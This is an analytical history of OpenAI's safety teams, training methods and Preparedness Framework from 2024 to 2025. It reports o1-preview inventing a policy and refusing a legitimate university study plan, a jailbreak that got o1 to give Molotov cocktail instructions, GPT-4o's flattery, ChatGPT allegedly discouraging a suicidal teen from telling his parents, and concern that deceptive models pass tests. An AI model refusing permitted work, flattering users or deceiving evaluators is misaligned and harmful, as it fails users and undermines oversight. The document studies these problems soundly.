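1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy, and the model writes replies whose reasoning refers to the policy. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor ones.
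3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model must now produce reasoning about a policy that is no longer in front of it, so it learns the content of the policy as well as how to apply it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores new replies against the policy, and the model learns to use its reasoning better.

People write the policies but do not have to write or label any replies. The model learns from the policy text itself, so the wording matters more. For the self-harm rule, the model could recall the difference between a person in distress and a novelist instead of relying on how closely a message resembles its training examples.

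OpenAI illustrated the method with an example in which a user asked, in a simple letter code, how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The user told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, identified the trick and went through the policy on illegal behaviour. It then refused.

The o1 system card compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not write out its reasoning. A score of 1 means the model behaved correctly every time.

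| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe replies, standard prompts | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Avoids unsafe replies, harder prompts | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Answers harmless questions that sound dangerous | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Avoids unsafe replies to text with images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Answers harmless requests with images | 0.48 | 0.96 |

These were large improvements at the time, mostly on the harder tests. It is unclear from these results how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment, because o1 was also more capable and had more time to think. On prompts with images, the refusal rate for harmless requests fell by about 50 percentage points with o1, but unsafe replies became slightly more likely.

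Teaching a model to consult policies also produced a new kind of mistake, in which the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. OpenAI ran a monitor for signs of deception over about 100,000 replies to synthetic prompts by o1-preview, an early version of the model. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the replies, and about half of those involved this mistake. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application in China. The model compared this to academic cheating, decided it was not allowed to write the plan and refused.

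Outsiders found it hard to examine the method because OpenAI had not published the policies or the training data. *STAR-1* (2025) had to write its own policies for eight categories of harm, using the public usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as a guide. Others tested the finished model. The Decoder reported that the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had persuaded o1 to write adult content and give instructions for a Molotov cocktail after it first refused.

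Zvi Mowshowitz had a more basic objection. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, he called the method good work for making models follow written rules, but noted that the tests used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) from before models reasoned in this way, and that new ones would target the reasoning. He was more worried that a model would judge a model's outputs during training, with people checking only afterwards. If the model's initial aims were wrong, he argued, the process could reinforce them. OpenAI described continuing research on monitoring chains of thought for deception, so it did not treat deliberative alignment as a complete answer. For Safety Systems' usual work, such as refusals and sensitive conversations, his point about jailbreaks matters more.

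### Safe-completions

With both methods, the model still had to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse, which was often too crude a choice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously, so a person with bad intentions could get the answer by rewording the request.

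Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the reply instead of the user's intent. The early training follows deliberative alignment, except that the model chooses between three kinds of reply. It can answer fully, give general information without dangerous detail, or decline and offer a useful alternative. In reinforcement learning, each reply receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

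r = h × s

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, so a completely helpful but clearly dangerous answer earns 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation that points the user to safe sources might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. (The helpfulness scores of 0.1 and 0.6 are invented.) The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining the risks, so the model earns some reward for helping even when it cannot do what the user wants. Rule-based rewards added the two kinds of score, so a high enough helpfulness score could in principle outweigh a penalty for breaking a rule. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the safety score is zero.

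OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illegal behaviour. The old version told the model to refuse any prompt that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model considers whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. It may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. The method thus needed work from policy writers as well as researchers. Vallone, Alec Helyar and Alex Beutel co-wrote all three papers, which is some evidence that the same group developed the methods one after another.

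Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with the users' identities removed. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and also two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The main results were these:

- GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous "dual-use" prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on malicious ones.
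- In the controlled pair, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on the others.
- On 620 prompts about biological dangers, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7% of o3's.
- Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the replies from the controlled model with the new training as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained one. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%.

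The controlled pair is a better test of the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models also differed in architecture, data and general ability, any of which could have made GPT-5 safer. The safety gains in the controlled pair were smaller, and safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues thought the additional failures were probably less serious.

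The automated helpfulness results are also partly due to the grading scale. Only safe replies were graded for helpfulness, and a bare refusal by definition got 1 out of 4, the lowest grade. A model that adds safety advice to its refusals will therefore almost always score higher, whether or not the user finds the advice useful. The human comparisons are more convincing because the reviewers used their own judgment.

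Two years after Weng and her colleagues proposed using GPT-4 as a moderator, OpenAI's researchers had moved from classifying text to shaping the whole reply, and others were doing similar work. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research, including the work of Yuan and colleagues, that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

The soft refusal for self-harm already included part of this idea in 2024, since it combined a refusal with sympathy and encouragement to get help. Yuan and colleagues grouped their test prompts into illegal activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. They had no self-harm category, so their results do not show whether safe-completions improved GPT-5's replies to people in despair.

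## 2024: Other safety teams close, Preparedness moves in and Lilian Weng leaves

At the start of 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike ran Superalignment, Aleksander Madry ran Preparedness and Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems. All four had left those jobs by the end of the year. Safety Systems took over Preparedness, and Superalignment's work went elsewhere or stopped.

### Superalignment closes in May

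Leike had put the Superalignment team at about 20 people, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). The team was already losing staff. William Saunders resigned in February, and in April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom it accused of leaking confidential information.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Leike resigned at the same time. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023. He soon changed his mind but never returned to the office, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. In a warm farewell note, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only, "I resigned."

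On 17 May Leike explained his reasons. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". For months his team had been "sailing against the wind", and it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, resistance to deliberate attacks, alignment and effects on society.

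Much of that list was other teams' work. Safety Systems was responsible for monitoring and for making models harder to trick, and Preparedness had its own team. Leike was therefore complaining that OpenAI gave too little to all its safety teams, not that it favoured one over another. His evidence was strongest on computing power, because his own team needed it. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that Superalignment never received the 20% that OpenAI had promised.

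Altman answered that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more work to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then posted a longer statement from himself and Altman, in which they said that OpenAI had "raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI". Mowshowitz thought the statement contained nothing new.

In a post on 21 May for an AI safety summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) listed ten safety practices, including abuse monitoring, child protection and election integrity. It said that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the risks of GPT-4o, and promised more time for safety testing before major launches. The list was a reasonable answer to anyone who thought OpenAI had stopped caring about the safety of ChatGPT, but a poor one to Leike, because none of the ten practices was a programme for controlling AI much smarter than people.

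In August, Altman promised at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to a press profile of Leike reproduced on Longterm Wiki. The 2023 promise had been to Superalignment alone. Under the new wording, work by Safety Systems also counted, so OpenAI could keep the promise without doing any research on superintelligence. The new promise could still have meant more computing power overall, since the old one covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

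OpenAI did not move Superalignment's research into Safety Systems. It said the work would continue in its research unit under John Schulman, a co-founder newly titled Head of Alignment Science, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, in August. Zico Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams were doing "some" of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He did not say how much had stopped.

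Outsiders disagreed about whom to believe. In a discussion on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy, one commenter did not consider Leike a credible narrator and preferred to judge OpenAI by its actions. The commenter counted its restrictive exit agreements against it but credited it for its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Another asked why anyone should trust the remaining staff's claim that the company was continuing the research, since they owned stock options. Both doubts were reasonable, because nearly everyone who could describe the team's resources had some stake in the matter.

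Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay, according to Obsolete. OpenAI dropped the policy that month after the press exposed it. Sutskever wrote his warm farewell note while the policy was in force. Miles Brundage and Weng left in the autumn and could have criticized OpenAI without losing their shares, so their friendly remarks are somewhat better evidence of what they thought than his.

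### The first Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to the committee (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five employees, including Madry, Weng and Schulman. It gave the committee 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and recommend changes.

The announcement came less than two weeks after the end of Superalignment, and some journalists treated the committee as its replacement. Taylor chaired the committee, and its job was to review how OpenAI made safety decisions, not to do research on controlling superintelligence. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, was therefore wrong to write that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge". Morris had better reason to expect that people would question Altman's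 membership. As CEO, Altman made the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so he was helping to evaluate a process that he ran.

### Preparedness gets new leaders in July

In mid-July OpenAI told staff that Madry would move to research on how models reason. The company called this a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new role did not appear nearly as prominent as the old one.

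Altman confirmed the move on 23 July. He wrote that two OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work", according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* (2024). Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who had been on the team since its first weeks, would manage much of its work.

OpenAI reassigned Madry several days before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman on 22 July about the company's safety commitments, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The letter therefore did not cause the reassignment. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on core AI safety in the new role.

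Critics saw the change as a demotion for the work as well as for Madry. In October Lovely wrote that OpenAI had given Madry's safety duties to another team and "effectively deprioritized" them. Altman's post supports the claim about the transfer, but Lovely gave no evidence that the work was deprioritized. Testing had not stopped, since OpenAI published Preparedness results in the o1-preview system card in September. An anonymous former senior employee later gave a more specific reason for concern, saying in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That remark is about Madry's standing with the leadership, which the team could lose even if its staff and tests stayed the same.

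### When Preparedness joined Safety Systems

OpenAI has not published a date for the move. The committee announcement of 28 May listed Madry as Head of Preparedness and Weng as Head of Safety Systems, with no sign that one reported to the other. The earliest evidence found of a change is Altman's post of 23 July, which put the head of Safety Systems jointly in charge of Preparedness and gave unification as the reason.

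An advertisement for research engineers on the Preparedness team began with OpenAI's standard description of Safety Systems, then introduced Preparedness. A stored copy dates from January 2025, so the move had evidently happened by then, but OpenAI could have written the text months earlier.

The move therefore took place between the end of May 2024 and January 2025, and probably began in July. Altman's post does not prove that the move was complete by July, because Weng could have supervised two teams without merging them. OpenAI may have formalized the move in a wider reorganization it announced in September.

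Preparedness still had its own head after the move. Candela held the title and later described himself on LinkedIn as the "Former Head of Preparedness". The team's duties also changed little. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, written by an employee in October 2023, mentioned testing models, assessing catastrophic risks and coordinating preparations for AGI, and all three are in the later advertisement.

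### Weng's promotion and the September changes

In August OpenAI promoted Weng to vice president of research and safety. Schulman left the same month, so of the three safety leaders OpenAI had named to its committee in May, only Weng still led safety work. OpenAI did not publish a list of the teams that then reported to her, but the title suggests that her remit was wider than Safety Systems and combined safety with research. When Mia Glaese received the same title in July 2026, The Next Web called it a newly created role, but Weng had held it two years earlier.

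The Safety and Security Committee finished its review in September, and the board adopted its recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) covered independent governance, stronger security, openness about safety work, cooperation with outside organizations and a single safety framework.

The first recommendation changed the committee's membership. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it, and OpenAI later declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left. The employees were also removed, and representatives of the safety and security teams would instead meet the committee regularly. The change made the committee more independent of Altman, but the head of Safety Systems no longer had a seat and had to persuade the committee from outside.

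OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the criteria for releasing o1 and the results of its safety tests, which suggests the committee was looking at particular models as well as general policy. OpenAI did not publish the committee's comments, so it is unclear whether the review changed anything about the launch.

The recommendation for a single framework had the most direct effect on staff. OpenAI planned to combine its safety and security rules for launches into one framework, with clearly defined success criteria and approval by the committee. As a first step, the company "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams" to work together more closely, but it did not say which teams had moved. The plan is consistent with Altman's explanation in July and suggests that bringing Preparedness and Safety Systems together was part of a larger effort, not only a way to fill the gap Madry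 had left.

### AGI Readiness closes in October

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. On 23 October Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the team would close. He had previously been the company's head of policy research.

Brundage said he resigned because he thought his research would have more effect outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done most of what he had set out to do, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. He also objected to increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish, as Fortune (2024) reported. He accepted that companies could reasonably limit publication, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy,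 but he wrote that by 2024 the constraints had "become too much" for him.

In the most quoted line of his announcement, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He treated whether they were on course to be ready when AGI arrived as a separate question, which also worried him, and he planned to spend the rest of his career on AI policy.

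In Obsolete, Lovely wrote that he suspected Brundage's departure had something to do with OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and he saw signs of deeper frustration in the post. Brundage did not mention the plan as a reason, and he told colleagues that they could still do important work at OpenAI. Lovely acknowledged that Brundage might really have few complaints, but pointed out that a critic who wanted safety-minded people to keep joining OpenAI would have a reason to be polite.

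Brundage told colleagues that the team's economic research group was moving to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The company spread the other members among different teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Brundage did not mention Safety Systems, although some of the teams that took in members may have belonged to it.

One policy researcher, who had studied tests for dangerous capabilities and the governance of AI agents, resigned soon after the team's members were reassigned. The researcher told colleagues that, with Brundage and the team gone, it was hard to see a place at OpenAI for that kind of research.

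### Weng leaves in November

Weng announced on 8 November that she would leave OpenAI on 15 November. "After 7 years at OpenAI, I feel ready to reset and explore something new," she wrote. She said she was proud of the Safety Systems team, which by then had more than 80 people. She also said she had "extremely high confidence" that it would continue to thrive. She did not criticize OpenAI or announce a new job. A spokesperson praised Weng's work on "rigorous technical safeguards" and said the company was confident that the team would continue to play a key role.

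Shapiro (2024), in *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, an article written with help from ChatGPT, connected Weng's exit with those of Sutskever, Leike and Brundage, and suggested that it might point to concerns inside OpenAI about the balance between commercial goals and safety. Weng had not said this. Shapiro inferred it from a pattern of departures that was not limited to safety staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, had all announced on the same day in September that they were leaving.

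Weng's later career does not suggest that she left OpenAI in protest either. She co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's AI company, which Schulman joined in February 2025. She left it in late July 2026, writing that stress and work had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". Within days she was back at OpenAI, working on recursive self-improvement, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. If she had quit because she thought OpenAI neglected safety, she would have had a good reason not to return, though she or the company could have changed in two years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) used her move as an example of how the leading AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. When companies hire this way, a change of employer is weak evidence of what a person thinks of either one.

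Johannes Heidecke became the next head of Safety Systems. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and had co-written the rule-based rewards paper with Weng. The Next Web reported that he took over in 2024, without giving a month. When he left in July 2026, it said he had held the post for two years, which would put his appointment near Weng's promotion in August 2024. But OpenAI was still working on a plan to replace Weng in November 2024, so he may have started only after she left. The earliest dated public use of his title found is from 26 April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI listed him as "Head of Safety Systems".

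Heidecke's appointment changed the team less than an outside hire would have. He worked on model alignment, reward systems and, according to The Next Web, the company's preparedness evaluations. His role in those evaluations is further evidence that Safety Systems' work had come to include testing for catastrophic risks.

### Consolidation or lost independence

Altman said the July changes were unifying OpenAI's safety work. That describes Preparedness fairly well, but OpenAI kept some safety work outside Safety Systems. Superalignment's research went to the research unit, and AGI Readiness's work went to the chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams. At the end of the year, Safety Systems was responsible for testing, training and monitoring models that OpenAI had released or was about to release. Long-term research and policy advice remained outside it, with fewer people and less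 prominent leaders.

The safety teams that OpenAI closed in 2024, which critics tend to call independent, were independent of product work but not of the company's leadership. Neither Superalignment nor AGI Readiness had to get a model ready for launch, and their members could spend years on a question that no customer was asking. But leadership decided how much computing power Leike received and what Brundage could publish, and both men complained about these limits while their teams still existed.

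Moving the teams' staff to other managers still did not replace what Leike and Brundage had done. Both were senior people whose main duty was to worry about powerful future AI, and they could press that concern without balancing it against a launch date. After the closures, someone studying the control of superintelligence was more likely to work for a manager with other priorities.

The Preparedness move is harder to judge because it had real advantages. If its testers had found in early 2024 that a new model, without safeguards, gave a beginner useful help in making a pathogen, Madry's team would have had to ask Weng's team for protections, wait for them and test again. With one organization in charge of both, the testers and the people training the model to refuse can plan together from the start, share staff and settle which job comes first. A former employee told Obsolete that safety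 procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", to the point that it was unclear what the company had promised or who was working on it. The remark is undated, so the problem may have existed before the merger, after it or both, but a merger is supposed to fix that kind of problem.

The Next Web made a similar argument about the 2026 dispute over Preparedness. It said a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, partly because its staff are not closest to the models. Putting the analysis next to the engineering could make it more useful.

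The disadvantage appears when the safeguards are not good enough. In the example, the testers might conclude that the model still helps the beginner, while the people who built the safeguards think the remaining risk is small. With separate leaders, Madry could have taken that disagreement to the Safety Advisory Group. Under one leader, the two sides might compromise before the group heard about it. That leader would also be responsible for both the quality of the safeguards and the report on whether they worked, and so would have a reason to prefer a favourable result.

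OpenAI's rules offered some protection against this. The Preparedness team still had to report its results to the advisory group, and from September the board committee could delay a release. Both safeguards depended on honest and complete reports from staff. OpenAI has not published an example of a disagreement between testers and builders from this period, so outsiders cannot tell whether any reached either body.

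## 2025: Safety governance is consolidated and Model Policy loses its head

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run Preparedness since July 2024, left the post after about eight months. In mid-April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. OpenAI had not announced the change. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably keep some role in the work.

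### Governance moves to the Safety Advisory Group

The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently reorganized its safety work and placed "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. She took over before Candela left, which suggests that OpenAI had planned the new arrangement in advance. According to the spokesperson, she was in effect running all the governance work, including decisions on which safeguards a model needed. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, such as evaluations and safety mitigations.

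The group's rotating leadership and one-year terms, which the spokesperson presented as part of the design, were already in the beta framework of December 2023. The Preparedness team's position had changed more. Version 2, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025, gives the team no duties of its own, not even the monthly report that the beta had required. The beta allowed "the Preparedness team" to request a fast-track review, but version 2 replaces the team's name with "we". The advisory group and "the safety organization leader", probably the head of Safety Systems, now oversee the framework.

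"All governance" was an exaggeration, because the CEO still made the final decisions and the board's Safety and Security Committee still oversaw them. OpenAI's October brochure *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists a third body alongside them, "DSB", which is probably the Deployment Safety Board that the company had run with Microsoft in 2023.

The new arrangement gave staff one place to take questions about launch rules. It also meant that OpenAI no longer had a publicly known executive whose main job was catastrophic risk and who had a team to work on it. Agarwal chaired a committee whose other members OpenAI did not name. The company called them "internal safety leaders" when it announced version 2 but "OpenAI leaders" in the framework, so it is unclear how many worked in safety. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*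 (2026).

### From test results to a launch decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a beginner make a pathogen. Under version 2, the decision to release it goes through these steps:

1. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the advisory group decides. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, some powerful agents that only employees use, and major changes to existing models, such as releasing the weights.
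2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.
3. The group reads the results in the Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.
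4. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write the Safeguards Report. For each way the harm could happen, they describe the protections against it, the evidence that these work and the risk that remains.
5. The group makes a recommendation, which the CEO or the CEO's delegate can accept or reject.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

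A model that the framework excludes at its first step skips the remaining steps. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card the same week it published version 2, saying the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, complained that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

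The written rules for the last step also became weaker. In the beta, OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without waiting for it to ask. Version 2 gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand more, but OpenAI no longer promises to send the documents automatically. The committee did have another source of information, because company leaders had agreed in 2024 to brief it on major models.

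O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, would not say that autumn whether the committee had ever delayed a release. He did not settle the question until he testified in 2026.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware also made the committee part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter received the right to attend all board meetings of the for-profit company as an observer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

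### Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made the framework narrower and changed what counts as proof that a model is safe. The main differences were these:

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
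| Other dangers | A continuing search for "unknown unknowns" | Five research categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
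| Evidence | The same capability tests, repeated with safeguards in place | Separate tests of how well each safeguard works |
| Critical models | Development continues only if safeguards reduce the risk to High | Development stops until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
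| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | Lower priority than continuous attacks on OpenAI's own safeguards |

OpenAI would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools available before frontier AI) and either immediate or irreversible. It said persuasion did not meet these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. The company would deal with persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, its Model Spec and its investigations of influence operations. It dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in the actual work.

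The change in evidence fixed a flaw in the beta, which could make a model look safe because it refused to answer dangerous questions. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen would score badly on a test of biological knowledge, but someone with a good jailbreak could still get the answer. Under version 2, OpenAI has to argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch a dangerous user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can combine these arguments, and it suggested evidence for each, such as the success rate of expert attackers.

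The required safeguards also depend on the category. At High, all three categories require stronger security against theft, and the biological and cybersecurity categories also require protection against misuse before an outside release. Cybersecurity is the only category in which High requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because a model good at hacking might break out of the systems that contain it.

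OpenAI made the Critical threshold stricter for cybersecurity but less strict in one respect for biology. The old cybersecurity threshold required a model to be able to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while the new one required this only for many well-defended critical systems. In the biological category, a model that let anyone create a known threat no longer counted as Critical.

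The self-improvement thresholds were new. A model reaches High if its benefit over the 2024 baseline equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research at a superhuman level, or if for several months it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. A step like the one from o1 to o3 would then take about four weeks.

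### The clause on rivals

The most disputed change lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

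The reasoning is that safeguards prevent little harm if the same dangerous help is freely available elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model already coached beginners through making a toxin, identity checks at OpenAI would inconvenience honest biologists and stop few attackers. The weakness is that the least careful company sets the standard, so OpenAI's safeguards could be only slightly better than those of a rival with almost none. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had risen.

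Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not remove them, and version 2 separately requires it to stop developing a Critical model until it has defined adequate safeguards. Another passage, which attracted less attention, has the advisory group consider in every review the risk that other companies' models already pose. Rivals' behaviour can therefore affect a decision without any public announcement.

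### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone", and that it pointed to a race to the bottom. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed distrust of OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than a rival, but argued that publicly admitting to weaker safeguards was better than weakening them silently. That is a fair defence of the clause, though it depends on OpenAI using it openly.

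Opinions on persuasion were also divided. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organization, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service because it is hard to test for before release. Influence campaigns develop over many messages after launch, so monitoring may be the better tool. However, high persuasiveness no longer triggers any requirement under the framework before a model's release.

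Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped its promise to test versions of its models given extra training for particular kinds of misuse. The forum post supports his point, but its writer said OpenAI had already ignored that promise, as well as its promise of independent audits. The writer called the new wording on outside testing weaker but more honest.

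The same writer found the phrase "sufficiently minimize" too vague to commit OpenAI to much. The new section on misaligned models improved on the single sentence in the beta. But OpenAI seemed to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model was safe, and a model trying to deceive its developers would also behave well in tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected more broadly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific dangers that OpenAI has named and can measure. It does not cover dangerous abilities that nobody has described yet, and version 2 dropped the beta's search for unknown risks. The September 2025 paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* compares the framework with MIT's list of 24 kinds of AI risk and finds that OpenAI gave priority to only three. It also concludes that the framework "requests"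 evaluations without demanding them. That reading is harsh, since the framework requires automated tests of every covered model before release, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce that requirement in 2025.

When Obsolete asked about a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, the spokesperson referred it to the new framework, said the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not very fair. In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models without long training runs, so it was releasing them more often and needed automated tests that could keep pace. This is consistent with the report of shorter testing. The disagreement is over whether faster tests are worse, and OpenAI did not publish the information needed to judge that.

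### Users in mental distress

The safety problem that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2025 was that some people became attached to ChatGPT or used it to feed their delusions, and some killed themselves after long conversations with it. The Preparedness Framework had little to do with these harms, which were far below its threshold of thousands of casualties. Within Safety Systems, they fell to Model Policy. Andrea Vallone, the team's founder, had spent the past year leading research on how models should respond to distressed or emotionally dependent users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

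The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI that summer, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" during long conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* summarized a New York Times investigation, which found that before GPT-4o's release, staff had discussed its tendency to flatter users, but the company had given more weight to performance metrics. OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025.

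On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. It also used an automatic router to send sensitive parts of conversations to models that handled them better. On 27 October it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its staff had written detailed taxonomies of distress, with descriptions of good and bad replies, and used them to train and evaluate the model. Model Policy did this kind of work, but OpenAI did not credit a particular team in the post.

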